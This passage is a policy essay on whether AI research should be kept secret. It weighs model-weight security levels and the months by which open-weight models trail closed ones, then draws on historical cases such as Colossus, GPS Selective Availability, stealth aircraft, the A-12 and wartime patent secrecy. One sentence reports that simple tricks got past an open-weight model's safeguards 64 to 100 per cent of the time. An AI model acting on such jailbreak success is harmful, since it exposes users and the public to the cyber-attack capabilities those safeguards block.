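- Level 3: criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
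- Level 4: routine operations by leading intelligence services.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable services.

Level 5 means withstanding an organisation of a thousand or more people, who may spend years recruiting staff, tampering with hardware in transit and measuring a building's electromagnetic emissions. Nevo told AI Frontiers that a project would need this only if it had to resist a capable state's top-priority effort. He also said most employees would not have to work in a sealed facility, since most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to the full weights. The hard part is selling the product because, according to Nevo, nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure outsiders cannot extract its weights.

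On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explained that a company at that level should survive ordinary cyberattacks but remains exposed to espionage by advanced states. Anthropic replied that defending against states would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection.

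If the report is accurate, it supports Harris and Harris on the companies' weakness and puts the companies two levels below what Aschenbrenner's argument would require. It doesn't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model, but the Fuchs case is a reason not to be too reassured by that, because the victim of a competent thief doesn't know the secret has been stolen.

ProtoThema notes that better security, through stricter access and tighter rules on research data, could also slow development while the companies are racing one another. Anthropic says it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of the weights. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so nobody can confirm the delay.

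### How far behind the followers are

The size of closed models' lead over open-weight models depends on what one measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a public closed model had matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the flagship open models he listed since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

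Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. In a separate comparison by country, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September. This slightly understates the gap because Mozilla compared hosted services, and most people who download the largest models can't run them.

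The gap between open-weight and frontier models is somewhat wider in hacking ability, which governments worry about most. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the figure in its title for GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu.

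All these estimates count from the date a closed model goes on sale, so they miss the time companies spend using it before release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, and the true figure could be higher if the November reports about unreleased models are right. Benchmarks can also favour the followers, who have an incentive to train for them.

The gap may soon widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that tighter rules on renting chips abroad, together with the defences against distillation, could put the Chinese laboratories nine months behind. If that happens, it will be mostly because of chip policy and the way companies sell their models, neither of which involves classifying research.

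### What a few months are worth

One reading of these figures is that AI secrets don't last long enough to be worth keeping. A government background check can take months or years, so some secrets would expire before a new researcher was cleared to read them. If an official had classified OpenAI's reasoning methods in September 2024 for ten years, the usual limit when no earlier date can be set, American academics would still be barred from discussing ideas that DeepSeek used in a public model the following January.

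A lead of a few months may still matter a great deal when progress is fast. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete is doubling about every four months, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. At that pace, a developer that is six months ahead has a model that can handle tasks nearly three times as long. In early 2025, when the doubling time was about seven months, the same lead meant tasks less than twice as long. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and added that "the months are denser now".

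The best test so far is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Selected defenders had access from April 2026 and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its own caution look wise and a rival look careless. Still, defenders plainly benefited from those five months, which they would not have had if Anthropic had published the weights. Five months is probably long enough to fix a web browser, but it may be too short to fix the control software of a power station.

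That lead did not depend on classified research. Anthropic withheld one model and its weights for a limited time and told the public that the model existed. For AI, the evidence favours this narrow kind of secrecy over classifying ideas. Weights are worth guarding closely because a thief who takes them has the whole model, and a dangerous model is worth holding back for as long as defenders are using the time. Many people are looking for algorithmic insights, so a country that hides one gains perhaps a few months and loses outside criticism. The exception would be an insight so far from what others are trying that nobody is likely to find it soon, but officials would have trouble recognising one.

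A lead can also give developers time for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that slowing down for an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In his view, the lead over China limits how long democracies can slow down. He wrote in November that six weeks is "very substantial" by that standard, since American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right on both counts, a 12-month lead would cover a one-year delay but not a two-year one, and a six-month lead would cover neither.

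ChinaTalk is more optimistic about how much of its lead the United States could keep if it slowed down. Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models that if American companies held back each new model for another six months, their rivals would lose about six months of new material, and the gap might stay about the same.

Neither argument includes an estimate of how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before accepting slower development how large it should be, and none had a clear answer. Without a figure, the wish for more lead time can justify almost any amount of secrecy, and there is no agreed point at which the country can start to use the time it has gained.

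## What restriction did to computing, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft

Secrecy that gives a country a few months' lead can also hurt it by keeping a technology from people who would have improved it or found new uses for it. This harm is easier to see in older technologies. Since the 1940s the British and American governments have paid for computers, networks, navigation satellites and stealth aircraft under very different rules, and many of the files are now open.

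### Colossus

In *Colossus*, Copeland calls the machine of that name the first large-scale electronic computer. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, led the team that built it. From early 1944, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used it against Tunny, the teleprinter cipher that protected messages between the German high command and its army groups. They had ten of the machines by the end of the war.

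The British government then hid nearly everything about Colossus. According to All About Circuits, officials had the records and eight of the machines destroyed, swore the staff to secrecy, and kept the last two machines until the 1960s. In 1975, after books about Bletchley had begun to appear, the government released some photographs and a one-page description, as the computer scientist Brian Randell recalled in Times Higher Education. It also let him interview the engineers, and he described the project at a conference in Los Alamos in 1976, as he recounts in *Ultra revelations*. The codebreakers' own technical report stayed secret until 2000.

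Officials had a decent reason for the secrecy, since a government that admits it can break a type of cipher soon finds that nobody uses it. The dispute is about how much the secrecy harmed British industry. By a much-repeated account, Flowers asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine after the war, and the bank refused because it didn't believe such a machine could work. He was not allowed to say that he had already built ten. Many engineers thought that a machine with thousands of valves, the glass tubes used before transistors, would break down constantly. Flowers knew that valves lasted if they were left on, but secrecy kept other engineers from learning that such a machine could work.

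The dates suggest that secrecy did not have a large effect on British computing, though. A contributor to *Colossus*, a thread on a retrocomputing forum, argues that the field had enough momentum anyway, and the standard chronology supports this. Max Newman had run the Bletchley section that used Colossus. He could not publish what he knew, but he could apply it at the computing laboratory he founded at Manchester, where a machine ran its first program in June 1948. Cambridge had a machine working by May 1949, and the British company Ferranti was selling computers in 1951.

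Britain also benefited from American openness. The US Army had kept its own electronic computer, ENIAC, secret during the war, but showed it to the press in February 1946. Maurice Wilkes, who built the Cambridge computer, attended lectures on computer design that summer at the American university where ENIAC was built.

Historians have other explanations for the later decline of Britain's computer industry. Mar Hicks blames the decision to push women out of computing jobs after the war, in a book that Cadence, a software company, summarised on its blog. American firms also had a much larger home market. Secrecy denied Flowers recognition for 30 years, and it may have kept the Post Office from building a computer business. But it is a poor explanation for the industry's decline, which came after British firms had started selling computers. Nobody can measure how many companies would have started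 earlier if they had known about the ten machines.

### The Pentagon's open projects

ARPA, as DARPA was called until 1972, paid for the ARPANET, a network connecting computers at universities and research contractors. In April 1969 a graduate student, Steve Crocker, wrote the first "Request for Comments", a memo that made a proposal for the network's software and invited criticism. The network carried its first message that October. Engineers still publish the internet's technical standards as Requests for Comments.

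In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a method for passing data between separate networks. They thanked British and French researchers, who were building their own networks, for their comments. The ARPANET adopted a version of this method in January 1983, and the internet still uses it.

The Pentagon restricted who could connect to the ARPANET but left its design public. Universities without a defence contract mostly couldn't join, so from 1981 the National Science Foundation paid for a separate network for computer science departments. In 1983 the Pentagon moved its military sites to a network that it could close off, where very few people could read their messages.

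ARPA also supported open research in AI. From the early 1960s it was the main funder of the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, whose researchers published their work and trained students from many countries. Direct military benefits were slow to come. During the 1991 Gulf War the armed forces used an AI program to plan the movement of troops and supplies, and DARPA officials later said that it had repaid 30 years of spending on AI. Funding for this open research was not secure, however. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military purpose, and the agency gradually reduced its funding for work with no obvious application.

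Strategic Computing was DARPA's attempt to turn this research into weapons. In its 1983 plan, the agency promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles around an aircraft carrier. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote a history of the programme, put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years.

DARPA's plan was public, so outsiders could criticise it. In December 1984 Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the ARPANET's switching computers, and two colleagues warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI would not make automatic systems reliable in the confusion of a war. DARPA went ahead anyway. The programme helped advance parallel computing but fell far short of the machine intelligence DARPA had promised.

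Kantrowitz would have expected public criticism to correct an error like this, but it didn't, at least not quickly. The same agency had run the ARPANET just as openly, with a far better result. Openness let other people use and criticise the work, but it could not make an over-ambitious project succeed.

### GPS

The US government published the information needed to build a Global Positioning System receiver, then deliberately made the free signal less accurate. A receiver calculates its position by measuring how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. The satellites send a signal for civilians and a more accurate one that the military can encrypt.

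Planners had expected the civilian GPS signal to be accurate to about 100 metres, but tests in the 1970s found it was accurate to 20 to 30, according to the hobbyist blog *Understanding Selective Availability (SA)* (2008). The Pentagon didn't want enemies to have that accuracy, so it introduced Selective Availability, which added errors to the satellites' reported time of transmission, according to Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability*. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an error of a third of a millionth of a second shifts a satellite's apparent distance by 100 metres. The error also changed, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, so that an enemy's calculated position would drift unpredictably, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000).

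The military began degrading the civilian GPS signal in 1990 and had to stop within months. According to the blog and histories of the system, the coalition preparing to fight Iraq didn't have enough military receivers, so its troops carried civilian ones. Officials turned the errors back on after the war.

Engineers found a way around the errors that the US government deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. Receivers near each other have almost the same error, so a station at a precisely known position can measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard did this for ships during the 1990s, which meant one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part was adding.

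On President Bill Clinton's orders, the government stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Official statements such as *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* had promised that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. Actual accuracy was much better. In the first few hours, the Air Force's GPS support centre measured a horizontal error of 2.8 metres, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. That figure isn't comparable with the official ones, which describe the accuracy users could count on nearly all the time. The fairest comparison comes from a reference station in Kentucky, where 95 per cent of a day's readings fell within 45 metres of the true position with the degradation on and within 6.3 metres with it off.

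People disagreed about why Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in the GPS signal, and Aviation Today reported one theory that he wanted to help Al Gore's presidential campaign. NASA's administrator flew to a conference in Edinburgh to announce the change, while European governments were planning their own satellite system. Officials also had a military reason, since threat assessments had concluded that ending the errors would do minimal harm to American security, according to a navigation textbook on O'Reilly. The military was developing ways to deny the signal in one region, according to an official page of answers about *Selective Availability*, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the feature, which made Clinton's decision permanent, according to another official page, also called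 *Selective Availability*.

It is hard to say how much harm ten years of degraded GPS signals did. Civilian use grew quickly in the 1990s despite the errors, and much of the later growth came from cheap chips and smartphones. The encrypted military signal has lasted much longer than the degradation. It relies on keys that the military can change, and civilians have never needed it.

### Stealth

In 1962 a Moscow publisher released *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* by Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who studied how radio waves scatter off solid objects. An object's radar cross section measures how strong an echo it sends back to a radar. Physicists could already estimate the reflection from a smooth surface by treating each small patch as part of an endless flat sheet, but this is inaccurate at the edges, where the sheet stops. Ufimtsev calculated the extra currents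 that flow near an edge and added their contribution to that of the surface.

Designers of stealth aircraft can tilt flat panels to send the main radar reflection in a harmless direction, but much of the remaining echo comes from edges. An engineer who can't calculate that echo has to build and test a model to find out whether a design will work.

The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated Ufimtsev's book in 1971 and left the translation unclassified. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, found it in about 1975. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division. Overholser told Rich that the Russian had shown them how to add the radar reflections from a wing's surface and edges to get an accurate total. Rich remembered the work as nine years old when it was about 13, so his dramatic account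 of the discovery deserves some caution. The American mathematician Joseph Keller had also published a theory of waves at edges in 1962. Lockheed might have managed without Ufimtsev, but probably more slowly.

Lockheed then developed its stealth aircraft in secret. It wrote a program that could calculate the radar echo of a shape made of flat panels, flew a small test aircraft in December 1977, and flew the first F-117 in June 1981. The Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988, about five years after it was ready for combat.

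The Soviet Union had paid for the research and published it, and the United States used it to build the F-117, a weapon against Soviet air defences. This is a weaker argument for secrecy than it looks, because Soviet designers could have read the same book for 13 years before Overholser did, and they built nothing like the F-117. They lacked interest and probably the computers. The case for openness made by Corson's panel on scientific secrecy depended on a country applying discoveries faster than its rivals, and here the slower country had published.

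Lockheed also used the open literature without adding to it. That works well for one company only while others keep publishing. AI companies are now in a similar position when they build on academic papers and Chinese open models but keep their own methods secret.

Part of the F-117's secret was its shape, which could not stay hidden once the aircraft was in ordinary use. Pilots flew it only at night until the Air Force acknowledged the aircraft. In 1999 Serbian forces shot one down, and its wreckage went on display in a Belgrade museum.

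### The A-12

In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for its aircraft carriers, under a contract that capped the government's payments at about $4.8 billion. The first flight was due in June 1990. The Navy ran the project as a special access programme from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991, after paying $2.68 billion, and no A-12 ever flew.

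Wayne Abba, who worked in the Pentagon office that checked the costs of large contracts, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the office could not do its routine checks on the A-12 because the programme was so highly classified. His colleagues got access on 26 March 1990, during a review of several aircraft. Within a day or two their chief, Gary Christle, reported that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling. He needed only the monthly cost reports that the contractors were already sending to the Navy, copies of which were held in the Pentagon under special access rules.

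Others had been trying to check the programme for months. In 1989 Tom Hafer, a Pentagon budget analyst, sent the Navy about six pages of questions. According to a teaching case from IMA, an association of accountants, the programme office refused to send him written answers because the project was special access, so he had to read them at the office and could not take notes. The Navy's cost analyst was under orders not to discuss her figures with him, but nodded slightly when he worked them out. Hafer's draft warning of an overrun of about $500 million never reached the deputy secretary of defense.

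In January 1990 Pentagon cost specialists visited General Dynamics in Fort Worth and had to hand over their notes for a security review before they left. The contractor lost one set, then decided the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General questioned any procedure that gives a contractor control over the papers of the people checking its work.

The Navy's own inquiry into the A-12, led by its lawyer Chester Beach, put less blame on secrecy. Beach concluded that the existing controls would have exposed the problems if people had used them properly, since several people with full access knew enough. The Navy's cost analyst had warned in 1989 that costs could exceed the ceiling by $200 million, but the programme manager reported lower figures. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the Navy secretary then censured and reassigned two senior officers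 and asked a third to retire early. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) listed excessive secrecy as one of four causes, along with protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and over-optimistic contractors. The fixed-price contract also discouraged the companies from admitting an overrun, because doing so would have reduced their payments.

Secrecy also did some damage indirectly. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of procurement, heard Christle's estimate on 4 April and didn't act on it. He told investigators that he regarded Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, but Christle was new to the programme only because secrecy rules had kept him out. On 26 April Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the programme was in good shape. Five weeks later the contractors admitted that it wasn't, and Betti resigned in December.

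It is unclear whether special access made this kind of failure more likely. GAO's *Special Access Programs*, a 1989 study by Congress's auditors, noted that military auditors had trouble getting timely access to such projects. The best comparison is GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992), a public summary of a classified study. It found that the Pentagon monitored special access programmes less well than others, with weaker contract controls and poorer record-keeping, but that cost increases, delays and performance problems were similar in both groups. McDonnell Douglas was also building the C-17, a military transport plane with no such secrecy, and that contract ran far over its ceiling too.

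Given the GAO's finding, the A-12 is not proof that secrecy causes overruns. But the public summary doesn't say how many programmes the auditors compared, and programmes whose problems are well hidden may look healthier than they are. The F-117 was at least as secret as the A-12 and it worked, perhaps because Lockheed had flown a small test aircraft first.

The cancellation led to a lawsuit that could not be finished because of secrecy. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas said they had failed partly because the government had not shared what it learned from building the F-117 and the B-2 bomber, two other stealth aircraft kept in their own secrecy compartments. The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) describes how the government gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to those programmes. Witnesses then accidentally revealed secrets that neither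 side's lawyers were allowed to know, and the trial judge stopped the questioning. He thought both sides had enough evidence to make a persuasive case, but that a ruling would be a "sham" with so many facts hidden.

The Supreme Court unanimously left the money where it was, so the government did not recover the $1.35 billion it wanted back, and the contractors did not get the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them. The two sides settled in 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to supply $400 million in goods and services. After 23 years, no court had decided whether one secret programme had failed because it lacked knowledge that another held.

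### How far AI resembles them

The effect of restriction seems to depend on how widely people could use the technology, how much its builders needed outsiders, and how much a rival could learn by watching it work.

| | Uses outside defence | Need for outside contributors | What a rival could learn from its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Few for the machine, enormous for electronic computing | Low | Almost nothing |
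| ARPANET | Enormous | High, because each site wrote its own software | Little beyond what was already public |
| GPS | Enormous | High for receivers and uses, low for satellites | The size of the deliberate errors |
| Stealth aircraft | Almost none | Low, once the theory existed | The shape, and more from a wreck |
| Frontier AI | Enormous | Disputed | A good deal from its answers, but not the weights |

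AI resembles GPS and the ARPANET in its breadth of use. The Pentagon could keep stealth secret for years with almost no harm to the civilian economy, because airlines don't need planes that evade radar. Restricting a general AI model would harm civilians much more and give them a strong reason to work around the restriction, as sailors did with GPS.

AI's need for outsiders is harder to judge. In 2019 Léveillé contrasted AI, which depended on a large public network of researchers, with hypersonic missiles, which a few well-funded militaries develop. He also cited a belief that Apple had fallen behind in AI because of its closed approach, but a belief about one company is weak evidence. Since then frontier research has moved inside a handful of companies that publish little, which makes it more like stealth research in this respect. The companies still rely on public software and outside testers,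 and nobody knows how long they would keep their pace if universities also stopped publishing.

AI is unusual in that some parts of it leak much more easily than others. A company that sells access to a model lets rivals train their own models on its answers, much as anyone with a receiver could measure the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. A model used only internally reveals very little, as Colossus did while it was secret.

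The cases are too few to separate these influences from everything else that varied, such as money, war, management and luck. They are also famous cases, like the ARPANET, and leave out the open defence projects that led nowhere and were mostly forgotten. Secret successes may still be secret, and secret failures are even more likely to be, since the public learned about the A-12 only because it became too expensive to hide. A defender of classification could also list successes such as the proximity fuse, the F-117 and the codebreaking at Bletchley. Economists have tried to get round these problems by comparing thousands of inventions, some of which the government kept secret.

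## How much secrecy slows research

During the Second World War, the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. It then lifted nearly all the orders on a single day, which gave economists something close to an experiment. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) tracks the secret inventions and the companies that owned them for years after the war.

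### Eleven thousand secret patents

Congress gave the patent office this power on 1 July 1940. Examiners sent reviewers from four wartime agencies any application that seemed relevant to defence, and if any agency asked for secrecy, the office stopped the application. The inventor got a standard letter forbidding disclosure, with penalties of a fine, prison and loss of the patent. The inventor could not appeal, but could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later.

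The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, one for every 25 or so patent applications filed. Between 1942 and 1944, they covered a quarter to a third of the applications in computing and communications, a category that included radar. Agencies could lift an order early, but reviewers tended to "play it safe" and leave it in place. The government cancelled nearly all of the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis.

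Reviewers chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as ordinary patents of the same type and year, so a simple comparison would make secrecy appear to help inventions. Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. Secrecy could last more than five years for an application filed in the summer of 1940, but it lasted only a few months for one filed in the spring of 1945. For each year, Gross measured the gap between secret and ordinary patents in the same class, then examined how it changed as secrecy got shorter.

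Among companies with no wartime research contract, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than ordinary ones ever to be cited. Secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely, as one would expect of better inventions. The difference is 13 points, or nearly 15 per cent of the usual rate. Secrecy mostly affected whether a patent got its first one or two citations, and Gross detected no effect on whether it became heavily cited. The missing citations were from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap faded after that, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on inventions but did not prevent them permanently.

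Companies that did research for the government showed no such effect, possibly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers. When Gross pooled all the companies, he found no significant difference, so the headline figure applies only to firms outside the war effort.

Gross also checked whether the companies kept inventing. For each company and field, he measured the share of wartime applications that the government had made secret and whether the company kept patenting in that field. The table compares a company whose applications were all secret with one that had almost no secret applications.

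| Companies | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Wartime research contractors | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Small (under 20 patents before 1940) | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| Large | −22* | −18* | −18* |

*Change in the chance of patenting in the affected field, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a figure that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.*

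These are very large effects for small firms, and they lasted 15 years. But few companies had all their applications in a field made secret, and most of the effect came from those with the highest shares. The small firms' figure for 1935–39, before any orders existed, was already down 27 points. That could easily be chance, but it leaves some doubt about how much of the later drop secrecy caused.

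A company that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains the drop, because small firms reacted more even though large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets. This inference is reasonable but indirect.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched five catalogues that the chemical company Du Pont published between 1938 and 1956. He looked for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The test covers only one company in one industry, and another firm may have sold something just as useful in the meantime.

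The policy also seems to have kept inventions secret. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents through other patents and the books that Google has scanned. Until 1945 these words were no more common than words from ordinary patents, and then their use jumped. But other security rules were in force at the same time, so he can't attribute the result to the patent orders alone. Word counts also cover only printed text, so they would not show whether spies had copied secret applications for Moscow.

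### What the patents say about AI

Secrecy also appears to slow research in peacetime. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they examined the public patents that the secret inventions had built on. They compared 1,313 of these with 3,176 similar patents whose successors were published normally. While a secrecy order was in force, follow-on inventions arrived about 40 per cent more slowly, and they remained scarcer after it ended. The decline was similar among companies outside the defence industry, so it probably isn't just due to defence contractors hiding more of their work.

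Inventors can work on something else, so a 40 per cent drop around one secret invention doesn't mean the whole field slows by 40 per cent. The fields with the most secrecy orders in Gross's data grew quickly both before and after the war. He thinks the effect on total invention may have been limited, but he had no clean comparison group and could not settle the question.

Classifying AI methods might do less of this kind of harm than the wartime orders did, because classification only prevents the follow-on work that publication would have produced, and frontier companies already publish little. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of Gross's study, suggested that voluntary secrecy by companies may slow progress too. If so, much of the loss in AI has already happened through companies' own choices.

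Secrecy would also harm small groups more than large companies. A big AI company with a government contract would be in roughly the position of the wartime contractors, who had a customer and some permission to share. A start-up or university group would be more like the small firms that gave up on a field. The wartime orders blocked both commercial use and publication. An order that stopped a company from using a method in its products would do much more harm than one that only stopped it from publishing.

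### Ideas that only a secret organisation would try

Gross and de Rassenfosse measured the effects of secrecy after something has been invented. Secrecy might also change which ideas people try. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, argue that secrecy helps government agencies pursue ideas that look reckless, shameful or silly at the start.

The argument uses a game between a researcher and her manager, in which the researcher has an idea that needs a pilot study. The pilot does political damage, such as the embarrassment of wasting public money, and so does putting the finished product to use. Whoever makes each decision suffers the full damage from it, and the other person suffers only a share, because they can say they didn't make the decision.

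In an open agency, the manager has to approve the pilot. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds, *V* the value of the finished product, *c* the political cost of using it, and *k* the cost of the pilot. In simplified form, the manager approves only if

*p*(*V* − *c*) > *k*.

In a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot without telling him. She bears the cost of the pilot herself, but if it works the manager will take the decision to use the product, and she will bear only a share *x* of that cost. She goes ahead if

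*p*(*V* − *xc*) > *k*.

Since *x* is less than one, some ideas pass her test and fail his, even when the two want the same things. In an invented example, the product would be worth 10, using it would cost 6, the pilot costs 2 and has a one in four chance of success, and the bystander's share is a fifth. The manager expects 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1 from the pilot, which is less than it costs, so he refuses. The researcher counts only a fifth of the cost of use, so she expects 0.25 × (10 − 1.2) = 2.2, which is more than the pilot costs, and she runs it in secret.

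Her manager gains from this. His expected gain from the pilot's possible success is 1, and he bears only a fifth of its cost, which leaves him 0.6 ahead. If he investigated, he would have to stop the pilot and get nothing, or approve it and lose 1. He is better off not investigating, even if it is free. Joseph and Poznansky think Congress may tolerate secrecy for the same reason.

They expect secret agencies to abandon more of their projects than open ones do, and to produce a few radical successes. The arrangement works best when the researcher has few scruples about the pilot but cares deeply about whether the product would serve the country, because the manager must rely on her report of the results.

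Joseph and Poznansky's two main cases fit parts of their model. In the mid-1950s the Air Force wanted to build a reconnaissance satellite. Its civilian head, Donald Quarles, would not allow even a mock-up without his approval, and he gave the project little money. Officers then planned to announce its cancellation and restart it secretly under the CIA. The secret project became CORONA, America's first spy satellite. But President Eisenhower approved it only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which had changed opinions of satellites. By then the Air Force might well have got its money without secrecy, and Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as outside their test.

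The other case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control. The agency's director, Allen Dulles, let the chemist Sidney Gottlieb spend $300,000 without the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. When an Army employee died after being drugged this way, Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgment but did not look into the rest of the programme, as the model predicts. But after about a decade Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to use, so in this case secrecy enabled a pilot that an open agency would have been right to refuse.

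Joseph and Poznansky list the internet among the inventions of small secretive teams, which is a poor example, since ARPANET's design was public from the start. They also cite DARPA managers who start and stop projects with little interference, but an agency can free managers from their bosses' interference without classifying anything. A small budget that nobody has to justify in advance would also protect managers politically, at least until the press reported what it had paid for.

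Kantrowitz wanted inventors to escape a hostile hierarchy by finding support outside it, while Joseph and Poznansky describe a researcher who hides her work from the hierarchy until she has results. Both could be right, since she needs to hide her work for a few months and then needs critics for the next few years. Joseph and Poznansky agree that secrecy is most useful early on.

This problem seems small in frontier AI. Researchers don't lose their careers when a training method fails, and companies and investors reward expensive risks. The model applies better to an agency that wants to try something unpopular, such as an AI system that picks targets. In that case, the public may have good reasons to want to know about the system before the agency pilots it.

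*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares "open" Air Force competitions, in which small firms could propose their own ideas, with competitions that specified the product. None of the projects in either group was classified, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of secrecy on military research.

### Compartments at Los Alamos

Secrecy can also slow a programme by keeping the people inside it from talking to each other. General Groves divided the Manhattan Project so that scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew little beyond their own part of the work. Production workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know what they were making. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

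Groves wanted the same rules inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Edward Condon, whom J. Robert Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy director, resigned on 26 April 1943 over the security arrangements. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant trying to do the job "with three hands tied behind your back", as Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*.

Oppenheimer relaxed the rules inside the laboratory within weeks. The physicist Hans Bethe suggested a weekly meeting at which scientists would discuss the whole project, and Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer answered that the meeting would improve morale, and that people who understood why the work was secret would guard it better. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, and by barring discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from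 Chicago or Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* notes that Los Alamos badly needed those schedules.

By June 1943 the laboratory gave written documents to anyone they would help to work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. It set no rules for conversation but asked people to think before they spoke. Ben Diven, a physicist there, remembered the meetings as one of the most important things about the place (Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*).

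Officials made up for this freedom to talk with colleagues by tightly controlling contact with people outside, including relatives. They put a fence nearly three metres high around the technical area, sent security men into the nearby towns and, from December 1943, had censors read the mail. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies.

No one can tell how much time the relaxed rules at Los Alamos saved, because there was no second laboratory under Groves's original rules to compare it with. But Oppenheimer and Condon both thought that strict compartmentalization would hurt the work, and Groves reluctantly gave way. The relaxed rules may also have helped the spy Theodore Hall, though Klaus Fuchs's job gave him enough access that he hardly needed them.

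A secret AI project would face a harder version of the same choice, because some of its most valuable ideas would take only minutes to explain. Strict compartments would keep such an idea from spies, but also from colleagues who would have spotted a mistake in it.

### Clearing AI researchers

A secret project also has to find people who are allowed to work on it. A contractor's employee who needs a first Top Secret clearance now waits 243 days on average, and one who needs a Secret clearance waits 197, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Investigators take 97 of the 243 days, and officials take another 126 to read the file and decide, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the delay.

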